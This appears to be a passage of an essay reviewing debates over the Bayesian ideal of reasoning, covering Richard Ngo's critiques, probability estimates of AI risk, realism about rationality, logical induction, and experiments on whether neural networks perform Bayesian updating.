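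All of this evidence supports particular habits, all of which Ngo could accept. It would support the ideal itself only if people who learned how the habits follow from probability theory forecast better than people who learned only the habits. Karnofsky, an enthusiastic advocate of the Bayesian mindset, concedes that it has "little evidence behind it and a thin track record", and that there is a large gap between the theorems and the practice.

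Ngo also describes how aiming at the ideal can go wrong. People who have learned never to be too confident give a 1% or 10% chance to something they think is almost impossible, because they don't trust themselves to go lower. If the outcome would be momentous, they may devote a lot of effort to it without any particular reason to expect it. People may also undervalue intuition and tradition. For example, someone may rightly expect an unusual management structure to fail because successful organisations avoid it, without being able to say what will go wrong or how likely it is.

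A reply to Karnofsky on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2023 discussed when explicit probabilities should guide action. A poker player who knows the rules and the deck can profit from calculating an opponent's likely hands. Someone who has never heard of card games should first find out what everyone at the table is doing. An ideal Bayesian never has to choose between these tasks because it already has a complete list of possibilities, but people have to divide their time between improving their list and assigning probabilities to what is on it.

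The 2023 reply quotes Alice and Bob and adds an argument from economics, the theory of the second best. When one condition for an optimal outcome cannot be met, the best remaining option may involve moving further from the ideal in other respects. The reply also borrows an example from Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher sympathetic to Bayesian ideas. Given 15 bits of evidence that Mars is in the east and 14 bits that it is in the west, the arithmetic favours the east by one bit, or odds of two to one, but Soares would rather ask whether Mars moves.

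A commenter on *Against strong Bayesianism* had given a similar example. If the data points lie on a parabola, fitting straight lines to them will never lead someone to try one. The commenter thought an ideal reasoner would avoid this problem because it never leaves out a hypothesis. Someone replied that people aren't ideal reasoners and don't start with every hypothesis in mind.

### Models instead of propositions

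Ngo made this gap central to his 2024 essay explaining why he isn't a Bayesian. Bayesians give credences to propositions, which are either true or false. Ngo thinks that most claims worth arguing about are true to some degree, and that people should reason in terms of models, which are structures that describe some part of the world.

Ngo's main example is the claim that the Earth is a sphere, which is mostly true. Every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre, so the claim implies that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from the Earth's centre. That sounds ridiculous, because it would mean there were no mountains. A valid inference has turned a nearly true statement into a plainly false one. Ngo's remedy is to separate claims made within a model from claims about the model as a whole. Within the spherical model, the points are exactly equidistant. The model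 as a whole is closer to the truth than a flat one, and is good for astronomy but useless for finding a ski slope.

He also argues that Bayesian language misdescribes science. One bit of evidence rules out half the possibilities, so 10,000 bits could pick out one theory from 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. If everyone with a doctorate in fundamental physics had contributed a single usable bit towards uniting quantum mechanics and gravity, they would have finished long ago. Physicists lack a good enough theory to test, and they spend most of their effort constructing one. Ngo therefore regards Bayesianism as a special case that applies when people have already listed all the relevant hypotheses and just one of them is exactly true.

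Some critics thought that degrees of truth were the wrong way to handle imprecise claims. One wrote that if a shop is said to be "500 metres away", the useful question is how many metres off the claim might be, which is a distance, not a degree of truth. The LessWrong user johnswentworth argued that a Bayesian model can handle vague words directly. For example, it can include a variable for what the speaker meant by "extinct", and that variable can remain uncertain even given every physical fact about the world.

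In a December 2025 review of his essay, Ngo returned to this exchange and objected that vagueness, unlike uncertainty, doesn't follow the laws of probability. If johnswentworth expresses the vagueness of "sphere" by giving 80% or 90% to "the Earth is a sphere", he must give at least as much to the claim that every point on its surface is equally far from its center, which is clearly false. This objection doesn't seem decisive. If "sphere" is used loosely enough to make the first claim true, a sphere can have mountains, so the second claim doesn't follow. A Bayesian can keep track of the two meanings separately.

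In the same review, Ngo regretted opening the essay with degrees of truth, since his main point was about models. The replies weaken that point less than the one about degrees of truth. One defender of the Bayesian framework agreed that it offers little or no help in finding good models, but denied that it hinders the search.

Ngo thinks aiming at the ideal hinders reasoning about advanced AI. He argues that nobody should be very confident about complex domains that nobody has sophisticated models of, such as superintelligence. In his view, stating credences as numbers hides whether they come from detailed models or vague speculation. His warning applies equally to confident predictions of doom and of safety, including the tiny probability of extinction that he mocked in 2020. One commenter doubted that the philosophy supported this warning, since a Bayesian can also have good reasons to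 be modest about superintelligence.

### Explicit probabilities about AI risk

Herd's post on bias among AI risk researchers cites *Against strong bayesianism* as one of three sources for the claim that Bayesian reasoning is "an ideal, not a method". This claim is milder than Ngo's argument, which doubts that Bayesian reasoning is even an ideal. Yudkowsky would agree with the milder claim, since he himself distinguishes between a standard and a recipe. But Herd's account of what goes wrong in practice supports Ngo.

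Herd's example is a reader who wants to update on a new constitution for Claude, the document in which Anthropic describes how its AI model should behave. The reader needs to know how much likelier such a document is in a world where AI turns out well than in one where it turns out badly, and Herd calls any answer a pretty wild guess. Few people could say whether a piece of evidence favours a good outcome by 1.1 to 1 or by 1.5 to 1, but the difference compounds. Starting from even odds, ten independent pieces of evidence at 1.1 to 1 lead to a credence of 72% in a good outcome, while ten at 1.5 to 1 lead to 98%.

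A more detailed model makes each guess easier but adds choices about how to divide up the problem. Herd compares two estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for disaster to occur, multiplied their probabilities and got about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Soares listed three broad conditions that must all hold for things to go well, thought each unlikely, and put the chance of disaster above 90%. They weren't answering exactly the same question, but framing alone can change the result. Someone who gave every item a probability of one half would get a risk of 1.6% from a six-step list like Carlsmith's and 87.5% from a three-condition list like Soares's.

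Forecasting skill may not help much here. Herd cites a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is trustworthy only when the environment is regular and the expert has had plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess and firefighting meet these conditions, but long-range political forecasting doesn't. Tetlock's forecasters could learn from many past questions, while the events that matter most in AI risk haven't happened yet. The 2023 reply to Karnofsky similarly argued that, before relying on long-range forecasts, we should know why good forecasters succeed on near-term questions and whether the same causes will operate in the distant future.

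Serious attempts to settle a disputed question by Bayes' rule are rare, even on LessWrong. A commenter on Ngo's 2024 essay mentioned one, a debate about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. It involved Rootclaim, a company that analyses controversies with explicit probabilities. The debate took a lot of preparation and mainly showed how heavily the conclusions depended on the priors, which it didn't cover.

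The ideal also can't always show who is biased. Herd describes a 2025 proof by a researcher named Little that, when an observer doesn't know what people believed beforehand, an unbiased Bayesian with a suitable prior could have reached the same beliefs as a wishful thinker. Two people who read the same evidence about AI and end up disagreeing more might both be updating correctly.

Coherence is still useful in Herd's comparison. Probability theory shows that someone who accepts both 1.6% and 87.5% as the risk of the same disaster has made a mistake. Herd found that he could make the two framings agree with his own overall estimate, but only by deliberately aiming for agreement. Otherwise, one would have pulled his estimate down and the other would have pulled it up. Like the person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6, he could see that something had to change, but he had to use his knowledge of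 AI to decide what.

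## Whether models of ideal reasoners tell us about AI systems

Even if the Bayesian ideal gives people little help, it might describe the AI systems that researchers will build. Ngo had doubted this since September 2018, when he coined the phrase "realism about rationality" for the view that simple, general theories can describe reasoning and intelligence.

### Momentum and evolutionary fitness

A realist about rationality, in Ngo's sense, thinks intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove theorems about it. Fitness is just as central to biology, but nobody can write a simple equation that gives an organism's fitness from its traits, because fitness depends on almost everything about the organism and its surroundings. For example, white fur helps a hare in snow but harms it in a forest. Ngo suspected that intelligence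 is more like fitness, since the examples we have, brains and neural networks, are both messy.

Ngo's main target was agent foundations, a field whose researchers look for mathematical theories of ideal agents in the hope of making AI safer. Much of this work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded.

One critic objected that biologists do have a mathematical theory of evolution. Ngo replied that such a theory yields conclusions like "species evolve faster when there are predators", which won't help anyone build a better bird. He expected an abstract theory of intelligence to be just as unhelpful for making AI safer, because it would yield similar conclusions, such as that agents with more computing power do better in new environments. But engineers built aircraft that fly faster than any bird without knowing most of what biologists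 know about birds. A theory of intelligence could therefore help someone design a machine from scratch even if it were useless for explaining brains.

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski later wrote a critical review of Ngo's essay. Demski found the word "realism" unclear, thought Ngo was attacking a straw man, and said that giving up realism would hardly change his view of MIRI's research. Ngo found the review helpful and admitted that he had confused understanding how something functions with understanding its nature. By 2020 he preferred to describe the disagreement as one about how much we can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AI systems we are worried about.

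*Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the dispute, describes a different argument, made by Rohin Shah, another safety researcher. Shah doubted that anyone can use an imprecise theory to build things two or more levels of abstraction above it. Programmers can write a web browser without thinking about transistors, but only because the description of each level in between is almost exact. If theories of rationality stay imprecise and real AI systems are several levels above them, the theories won't help much.

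According to the wiki page's interpretation, Demski thinks that learning to build agents from the ground up would also help people predict roughly what other AI systems will do. The page also raises the difficulty that even a precise theory may not apply to systems built without it. This seems the most serious problem today, because companies train their models rather than design their reasoning step by step.

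### What a limit says about finite cases

Ngo argues in *Against strong bayesianism* that we shouldn't expect to learn much about thinking from a different operation that matches it only in an infinite limit. The strongest reply came from a commenter who wrote sarcastically that we should then also give up thermodynamics, which treats a gas as if it had infinitely many particles, and big-O analysis, which compares algorithms by how their running times grow as the input grows.

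Both of these work very well. Sorting a list by comparing every pair of items takes about n²/2 comparisons, while better methods take about n log n. For a million items, that is 500 billion against 20 million, so the methods that are faster in the limit are already faster for a list that fits on a phone. With gases, we also know how quickly the behavior approaches the limit as the number of molecules grows. If a box holds 100 molecules, the number in the left half typically differs from 50 by about 10%. With 10²² molecules, it typically differs from half the total by about one part in 100 billion.

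Matrix multiplication, an example given by a commenter, shows how a limit can mislead. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. The best methods known in theory take fewer than n²·⁴, apart from a constant factor, but that factor is so large that nobody uses them. If it were a trillion, for example, these methods would be faster only for tables with more than 10²⁰ rows. The commenter concluded that people should demonstrate that a limit works in practice each time they apply reasoning from limits to a new domain.

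Ngo's answer was similar. He didn't know a general rule for telling useful abstractions from useless ones, and he conceded that nobody could have been sure in advance that the constants that big-O analysis ignores would matter so little. But he thought that when no abstraction of a phenomenon has passed empirical tests, people overrate their best mathematics, because "proofs are the only things that look like concrete progress".

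This answer seems right about Solomonoff induction. Nobody has an estimate, comparable to the one for molecules in a box, of how close a given AI system is to it, and Sterkenburg's result that more computation can temporarily worsen its predictions suggests that such an estimate would be hard to get. But the reply does refute the general principle in Ngo's post, because a limit can be informative even if it is a different kind of operation.

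The sarcastic commenter thought that Bayesianism had already passed its tests in statistics, robotics and brain research. Physicists kept quantum mechanics although it doesn't explain everything, and any better theory must agree with it where it works. The commenter expected a future theory of intelligence to agree with Bayesianism in the same way. Ngo replied that non-Bayesian methods did much better in most of those applications, and placed himself in the "throw a massive neural network at it" camp. He also complained that nobody had stated the Bayesian ideal in a form that evidence could refute. The commenter suggested testing it by finding a case where we can calculate what the ideal would do, and then outperforming it.

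### Bayesian agents as a useful fiction

Another commenter, like Ngo, rejected strong Bayesianism but wanted to keep Bayesian models of AI systems. Economists and political scientists model people as if they had exact credences and preferences, without believing that they do. The commenter, who studied how groups of AI systems might fail to cooperate, expected the same approach to be useful for AI.

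A small example shows what such a model can do. Suppose two AI systems are dividing $10, and the first makes a single offer. The second will fight if it expects to gain more that way. Fighting would bring it $6 if it is strong or $2 if it is weak, but the first system doesn't know which it is. If the first offers just above $6, the second will accept, leaving the first almost $4. If it offers just above $2, a weak opponent will accept, leaving the first almost $8, but a strong one will fight, leaving it only $1. If the first system's credence that the other is strong is 30%, the low offer is worth about 0.7 × $8 + 0.3 × $1 = $5.90. That is more than the almost $4 it would keep with the higher offer, so it makes the low one. Three times in ten they fight and share $7, when they could have shared $10. If its credence is above 4/7, or about 57%, the first system makes the higher offer and they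 don't fight.

The two systems fight because they lack information, not because either makes a mistake. The commenter argued that ideas like this one, or like costly signalling (proving strength by doing something a weaker party couldn't manage), are hard to state clearly without a formal model of beliefs and preferences. Ngo accepted that the ideas were indispensable but doubted that they had to be stated crisply. He compared the commenter to someone who looks for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there.

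Ngo expected Bayesian models to work for very simple situations, where the modeller can list the possible states. In complex ones, he thought the modeller would mostly have to consider how the agents actually think. He also objected to the term "boundedly rational", which economists use for agents that fall short of the ideal because their resources are limited. He thought it was as misleading as calling animals "boundedly sized" and studying them with a model in which every animal is infinitely large. The commenter answered that idealisation alone doesn't make a model useful, but that this one had proved useful for many kinds of agent. They agreed to continue the conversation elsewhere.

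The comparison with animals doesn't fit the bargaining model, which contains no infinite quantity. The model has two possibilities, one credence and a few sums of money, all of which a real AI system could handle. But the model would predict little about a system whose behaviour in negotiations depends on habits it picked up in training.

The same commenter suggested building some AI systems to be more Bayesian. Two systems that could state their preferences and credences as numbers could calculate a fair bargain, and people wouldn't have to hope that a willingness to compromise would emerge from training. Ngo wanted to discourage this because he saw no good reason to think that advanced AI could have explicit preferences of this kind. The commenter replied that the systems would need to state such preferences only in limited circumstances.

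### Logical induction

Some researchers in agent foundations had already tried to make the ideal more realistic by dropping logical omniscience. An ideal Bayesian already knows every digit of pi, while a bounded reasoner has to treat all ten possibilities for a far-off digit as equally likely until someone calculates it.

Logical induction, which MIRI researchers published in 2016, treats such credences as prices in a market where computer programs buy and sell bets on mathematical statements. If the market gave 20% to each far-off digit being a 7, a trader could sell those bets repeatedly and profit as the digits came in. The price therefore has to fall towards 10%. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trader who can calculate its trades reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

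*Radical Probabilism* explains why this takes the theory beyond Bayes' rule. A reasoner that thinks for longer may change its credences without observing anything new, and it can't predict the change, because predicting it would mean finishing the calculation. The Dutch book argument for updating by Bayes' rule fails here. In the earlier example, the bookmaker had to know in advance that the person would jump to 0.9. If the bookmaker knows this and the person doesn't, the bookmaker profits from having better information, and the profit doesn't show that the person updated irrationally.

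A logical inductor's prices must also eventually settle, even when none of its hypotheses is true, whereas an ordinary Bayesian's credences can keep changing forever. Suppose a Bayesian considers only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads one time in three or two times in three, when the coin is really fair. The credence in each hypothesis returns to 1/2 infinitely often, and each time the next toss moves it to 1/3 or 2/3. A bookmaker could profit forever by buying bets when the credence is low and selling them back when it is high. The guarantee that prices settle matters for AI systems because an agent can't completely model a world that contains other agents like itself, just as two players of rock-paper-scissors can't both predict each other perfectly.

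Ngo thought his argument probably applied to logical inductors too, but said he was less confident about this. His post gives no separate argument for it, though the parallel is fairly clear. A computer can run logical induction in principle, unlike Solomonoff induction, but the algorithm simulates an ever-growing list of traders and would be far too slow to use. Its main guarantees concern the long run. But logical induction allows for changing one's mind by thinking, which Alice's ideal couldn't do, so it has more in common with reasoning than the ideal Ngo criticised.

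### Evidence from trained networks

Some people in agent foundations don't think the field needs experiments. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) finds it hard to imagine a relevant experiment because powerful agents don't exist yet, and compares the field to the theory of computation, which needed little experimental data. One commenter objected that people and current AI models do exist, and asked why anyone should trust a theory of agents that doesn't cover either. Another pointed out that Einstein's thought experiments and Turing's machines came from thinking about first principles. The first commenter answered that experiments later refined such ideas and eliminated their failed rivals.

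For Bayesian inference, at least, researchers can run such tests. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on symbols from machines whose rules they knew. One machine had three hidden states. An observer who knows its rules can use Bayes' rule to update a credence in each state after each symbol. Since the three credences add up to 1, they can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for this machine the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. The researchers trained the network only to predict the next symbol, but they found the same fractal when they used a linear map to look for the credences in its internal activity. In another case the network kept track of differences between states that didn't affect the next symbol but did affect later ones.

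Follow-up work found ways that networks depart from the exact calculation. In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues, including Daniel Filan, found that a transformer's first layer performs only a constrained form of Bayesian updating. It combines evidence from all the earlier symbols in parallel, whereas Bayes' rule would process them in order. Later layers improve the result. In 2026 Shai and colleagues found that transformers tend to represent a process as separate parts. Early in training, they do this even when the parts aren't quite independent, which loses some accuracy. Representing the parts separately can be much more compact. With five parts of three states each, it takes only 10 credences, whereas describing all 243 joint states takes 242.

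Here the Bayesian answer helps explain what the networks do, and the limits of the hardware explain the rest. This supports the comparison with a Carnot engine better than anything in the 2020 thread. But the researchers chose processes with a few states and fixed rules, for which the exact Bayesian calculation is easy. A network that tracks three credences is no evidence that larger networks approximate Solomonoff induction, and a weak Bayesian could accept all of these results.

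Large language models have done worse on tests of Bayesian updating. In 2024 Fabian Falck and colleagues gave several of them sequences such as coin tosses and checked whether their predictions drifted as the models generated further tosses. A Bayesian's predictions shouldn't drift on average. For example, someone who starts with no idea of a coin's bias and sees 6 heads in 10 tosses should give heads a probability of 7/12. After another toss, this becomes 8/13 if the coin lands heads or 7/13 if it lands tails, and the average, weighted by the chance of each, is still 7/12. The models' predictions drifted, and their uncertainty didn't shrink with more data as it should have.

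The researchers concluded that the models weren't doing Bayesian inference on these tasks. The models' behavior might still fit another Bayesian description. A model trained on human writing may treat a list of coin tosses as made up by a person, and made-up lists have different patterns from real ones. The models tested are also several generations old.

In 2025 Linlu Qiu and colleagues tested whether language models could learn a user's preferences over five rounds of choosing among three flights. Most models improved little after the first round, while a Bayesian program kept improving. The researchers then trained models to imitate the Bayesian program's guesses, including its wrong ones. This worked better than training them on the correct answers, and the improvement carried over to hotels and online shopping. As the commenter on bargaining had suggested, making an AI system more Bayesian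 can therefore help, at least when the programmer can list the possible preferences in advance.

When Ngo praised massive neural networks in the 2020 thread, the sarcastic commenter replied that they fail at most practical problems because they need astronomical amounts of data, and that only Bayesian methods would work reliably at a small company with a few thousand data points. A 2025 paper in *Nature* by Noah Hollmann and colleagues bears directly on this claim. It describes TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables with up to 10,000 rows. In 2.8 seconds, TabPFN outperformed a combination of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours.

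That refutes the claim that neural networks can't handle small datasets, but it is little evidence against Bayesianism. The researchers trained TabPFN on millions of artificial datasets, which act as its prior, and the training pushes the network towards the predictions a Bayesian with that prior would make. TabPFN still needed a huge amount of data, but the company doesn't have to supply it because it can be artificial. The commenter was right that a good prior is valuable, but was wrong to think that neural networks couldn't use one.

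### Ngo's change of view

By 2025 Ngo was himself looking for a deep theory of intelligence. After leaving OpenAI, he proposed "coalitional agency", the idea that an agent is made up of smaller agents that compete and cooperate, and that each of these is made up of still smaller ones. He wanted a theory that would apply equally to parts of a mind, whole people, companies and countries.

Ngo now said that the usual theory, in which agents maximise expected value, was very productive in simple settings such as bargaining. This brought him closer to the 2020 commenter's position. But he thought the theory worked poorly for agents that learn new concepts, because a new concept can change an agent's beliefs and desires at the same time.

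He also thought the theory handled mergers badly. Suppose two agents each want as much cake as possible and combine into one that maximises a weighted sum of their preferences. The merged agent gives all the cake to the side with the larger weight, or doesn't care who gets it if the weights are equal. Each agent also has a reason to lie about its preferences before the merger. Ngo prefers procedures like "I cut, you choose", which protect both sides without requiring honesty. One commenter defended the usual theory by pointing out that the merged agent could give the cake to whichever side was easier to supply, so both might expect to gain. Ngo thought this would fail once the bargaining was less idealised.

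Ngo suggested combining beliefs through prediction markets like the one in logical induction. He said he used to see agent foundations mainly as the study of unlimited computing power, which he still didn't consider very relevant. He had come to value the field as the study of idealised interactions between agents, and realised that logical induction had been both kinds of study at once.

Others still defend the older ideal. AIXI is an imaginary agent that predicts by Solomonoff induction and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Announcing AIXI Labs*, from July 2026, the lab's founders say they believe that AI agents trained by trial and error over long periods will converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. They acknowledge that they need to make this more rigorous, and that they don't know how closely or by what route the agents would converge.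 In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, the AIXI researcher Cole Wyeth notes that many researchers in agent foundations use AIXI as a negative example, while leading machine learning researchers seem to like it better.

Wyeth had earlier argued, against Ngo, that a weak approximation of AIXI learned a variety of games from scratch, and that the best game-playing programs don't look like coalitions. Ngo agreed that coalitional agents and AIXI would become alike in the limit. But he expected AIXI to be relevant only once an agent could plan in the real world as precisely as the best programs play chess, a level he placed well beyond superintelligence. Wyeth later began to doubt that Bayesianism is a complete theory of intelligence, partly after talking to Ngo and reading Sterkenburg's thesis, but wasn't persuaded by coalitional agency.

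The critic who commented on Altair's post quoted an old exchange in which someone compared theorists of intelligence to astronomers who assumed that planets move in circles. The astronomers were wrong, but their search for a simple rule eventually succeeded. Ngo replied in that exchange that sociologists who tried the same approach to human happiness might spend a long time on elegant equations built on unjustified simplifications.

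Ngo replied in the thread that his position had changed "dramatically" and he now endorsed something very close to what he used to call rationality realism. He added that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. But he hadn't accepted Bayesianism as the theory he was looking for, and in his review that December he still defended his case against it.
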